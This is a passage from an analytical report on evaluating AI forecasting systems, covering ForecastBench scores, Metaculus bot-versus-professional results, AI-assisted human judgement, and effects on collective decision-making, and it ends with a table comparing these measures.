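If the market's probability for an event is 60%, a forecaster's is 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The two that came closest to clearly beating it were Cassi's system, at −0.022, and the superforecasters, at −0.017. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests, but other people had singled out these two entries beforehand, which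 makes the results more credible than if they had been found by searching all the entries.

ForecastBench also ran its own baseline models with and without the market price. On the leaderboard's Brier Index, where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. So most of their improvement over guessing came from the market, and their own reasoning made the forecast slightly worse. Cassi's system beat the price, so these results don't show that it copies the market, but a good score on market questions doesn't by itself show that the system's own understanding produced it.

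The index is also a bad way to track forecasting skill over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their adjusted score hadn't changed. The index fell because its formula adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had become harder. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the index keeps the same rankings as the Brier score. That is true on any one day, but a fall over several months doesn't necessarily mean that forecasting got worse.

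### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots each season. The ten bots that do best on the other questions form a team, and

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

for the outcome that occurs. If the bots gave 60% to something that happened and the professionals 75%, the score is 100 × ln 0.8, or −22. The last column of the table converts each average back into probabilities.

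| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
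| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero | 0.3% lower |

In the latest season, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the difference between the bots and the professionals is far too small to be significant, and so is the change since spring. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had won every season by a large margin, which fits the results up to mid-2025 but not those from 2026.

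The series doesn't look like a steady trend, since the bots fell further behind for most of a year and then nearly caught up within the next. The software around the models, called a harness, accounts for some of this. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that gave OpenAI's o3 a news summary and a fixed prompt came second of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of that kind came 18th of 173, and Metaculus concludes that developers have become better at building forecasting harnesses. As with ARC-AGI-3, the score measures a model and its harness together. In February, Metaculus projected that AI systems would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

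On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that, among hundreds of entrants, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. A person won the previous cup, and an AI system came third. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million. Anyone can enter the cup, so its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and its questions resolve within four months. Forecasts several years ahead are harder to test because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

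According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch uses AI to produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If the two are about equally accurate, AI has made forecasts much cheaper without making them more accurate.

### Whether people judge better with AI help

None of these contests was designed to test whether AI help improves people's own judgement. That requires giving the same questions to people alone, to AI alone, and to people who can consult AI. Suppose people alone average a Brier score of 0.21, the AI 0.15, and people with the AI 0.18. The help has improved people's forecasts, but they would have done better to accept the AI's answers unchanged. A study without the AI-alone group would show only the improvement.

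Testers also need to measure confidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an AI's fluent argument leads someone to raise their estimate from 70% to 95%. They feel better informed, but their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27. A questionnaire about how useful the AI was would not detect this.

ForecastBench provides some indirect evidence, because its superforecasters also had help from the market price. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, and another described moving towards a more confident crowd. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. The baseline models also used the price but did worse than the market. These were exceptional forecasters, though, and the advice was a single number with no argument attached. Less skilled people may find it harder to tell when to overrule an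 AI, especially one that explains itself well.

The evidence for help from other people is stronger. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently outperformed individuals. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and the company keeps people involved in all its client work. It says it hasn't found language models that match its superforecasters in that work, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

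### AI and collective reasoning

Advocates think cheap forecasts could improve how societies make decisions. One hoped-for use, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is answering conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut police funding. Prediction markets rarely offer these, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition never comes true. An AI forecaster will answer at once, and anyone can ask it about a decision too small or local for a market.

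An AI forecaster also gives reasons, which may help more than the probability itself. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so nobody might be able to tell if the rate had halved. Someone planning a project against colds could act on the lack of a routine count even if they doubted the 7%.

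But the best evidence for AI forecasters concerns ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still consider them weaker than top superforecasters on these. A correct conditional forecast isn't necessarily useful for policy either. If a party tends to win when the economy is already weakening, a downturn is more likely given its victory, even if the victory doesn't cause one. A government choosing a policy wants to know what the policy will cause, and a Brier score on observed events doesn't test that.

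Critics also worry that AI forecasts add little independent judgement. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on decisions by the US central bank, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. If many people consult systems that rely on the same prices, their opinions will move together, and the prices will then contain less independent information. Adding forecasters doesn't help if they add only noise. In Metaculus's summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far below the ten best bots.

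Access to AI forecasting may also be unequal, so better forecasts may not lead to better public reasoning. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky of the forecasting start-up Preseen expects AI systems to dominate the public prediction markets, leaving little for ordinary investors who can't afford them. He says hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy because they move fast when they see a chance to make money.

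Accurate forecasts help only if somebody uses them. A forecaster who works with Preseen argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI is close to human performance at forecasting, and that the harder problem may be working out how decision makers should use its forecasts. The official in charge of the camps might receive a well-judged forecast of a 30% chance of cholera and still not know whether that justifies moving 5,000 people. The answer depends on what moving them costs, how many lives it might save, and whether something cheaper would work, and testing the forecast alone covers none of this.

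### Can any of these give a yearly rate?

Bastani and colleagues' rate of 0.015 a year is the nearest thing to one. But their straight line can't continue for long, because from 0.102 it would reach a perfect score in under seven years. Some of the error must come from events that nobody could predict, like the floor E in Hoffmann's formula, and nobody knows how large that part is. The same two scores therefore imply different rates of progress depending on the floor. If the floor were 0.08, the avoidable error would have fallen by 41% in the year to October 2025, a halving time of about 1.3 years. If it were 0.06, the fall would be 26% and the halving time about 2.3 years. With no floor, the fall would be 13% and the halving time about 5 years.

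The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it tests | What testers hold fixed | Unit | Ceiling | Yearly rate today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG-style comparison | Overviews of a document collection | Documents and questions | Share of comparisons won | 100% against a given rival | No, it depends on the judge and the rival |
| iAgentBench | Short answers that join several sources | Questions and search set-up | Percentage correct | 100% | No, one round of 2025 models |
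| ForecastBench | Probabilities of future events | Difficulty, by adjustment, and the 2024 human forecasts | Brier points | Unknown limit of predictability | Roughly 0.015 points for 2024–2025, but no doubling time |
| Metaculus, bots against professionals | Probabilities of future events | Questions, with a new human baseline each season | 100 × log ratio of probabilities | No fixed maximum, but shrinking room as forecasts improve | No, the series is too erratic |
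| People with and without AI | Accuracy of people's beliefs, or results of their decisions | Questions, time and people's skill | Change in Brier score or in results | Depends on the decision | No |
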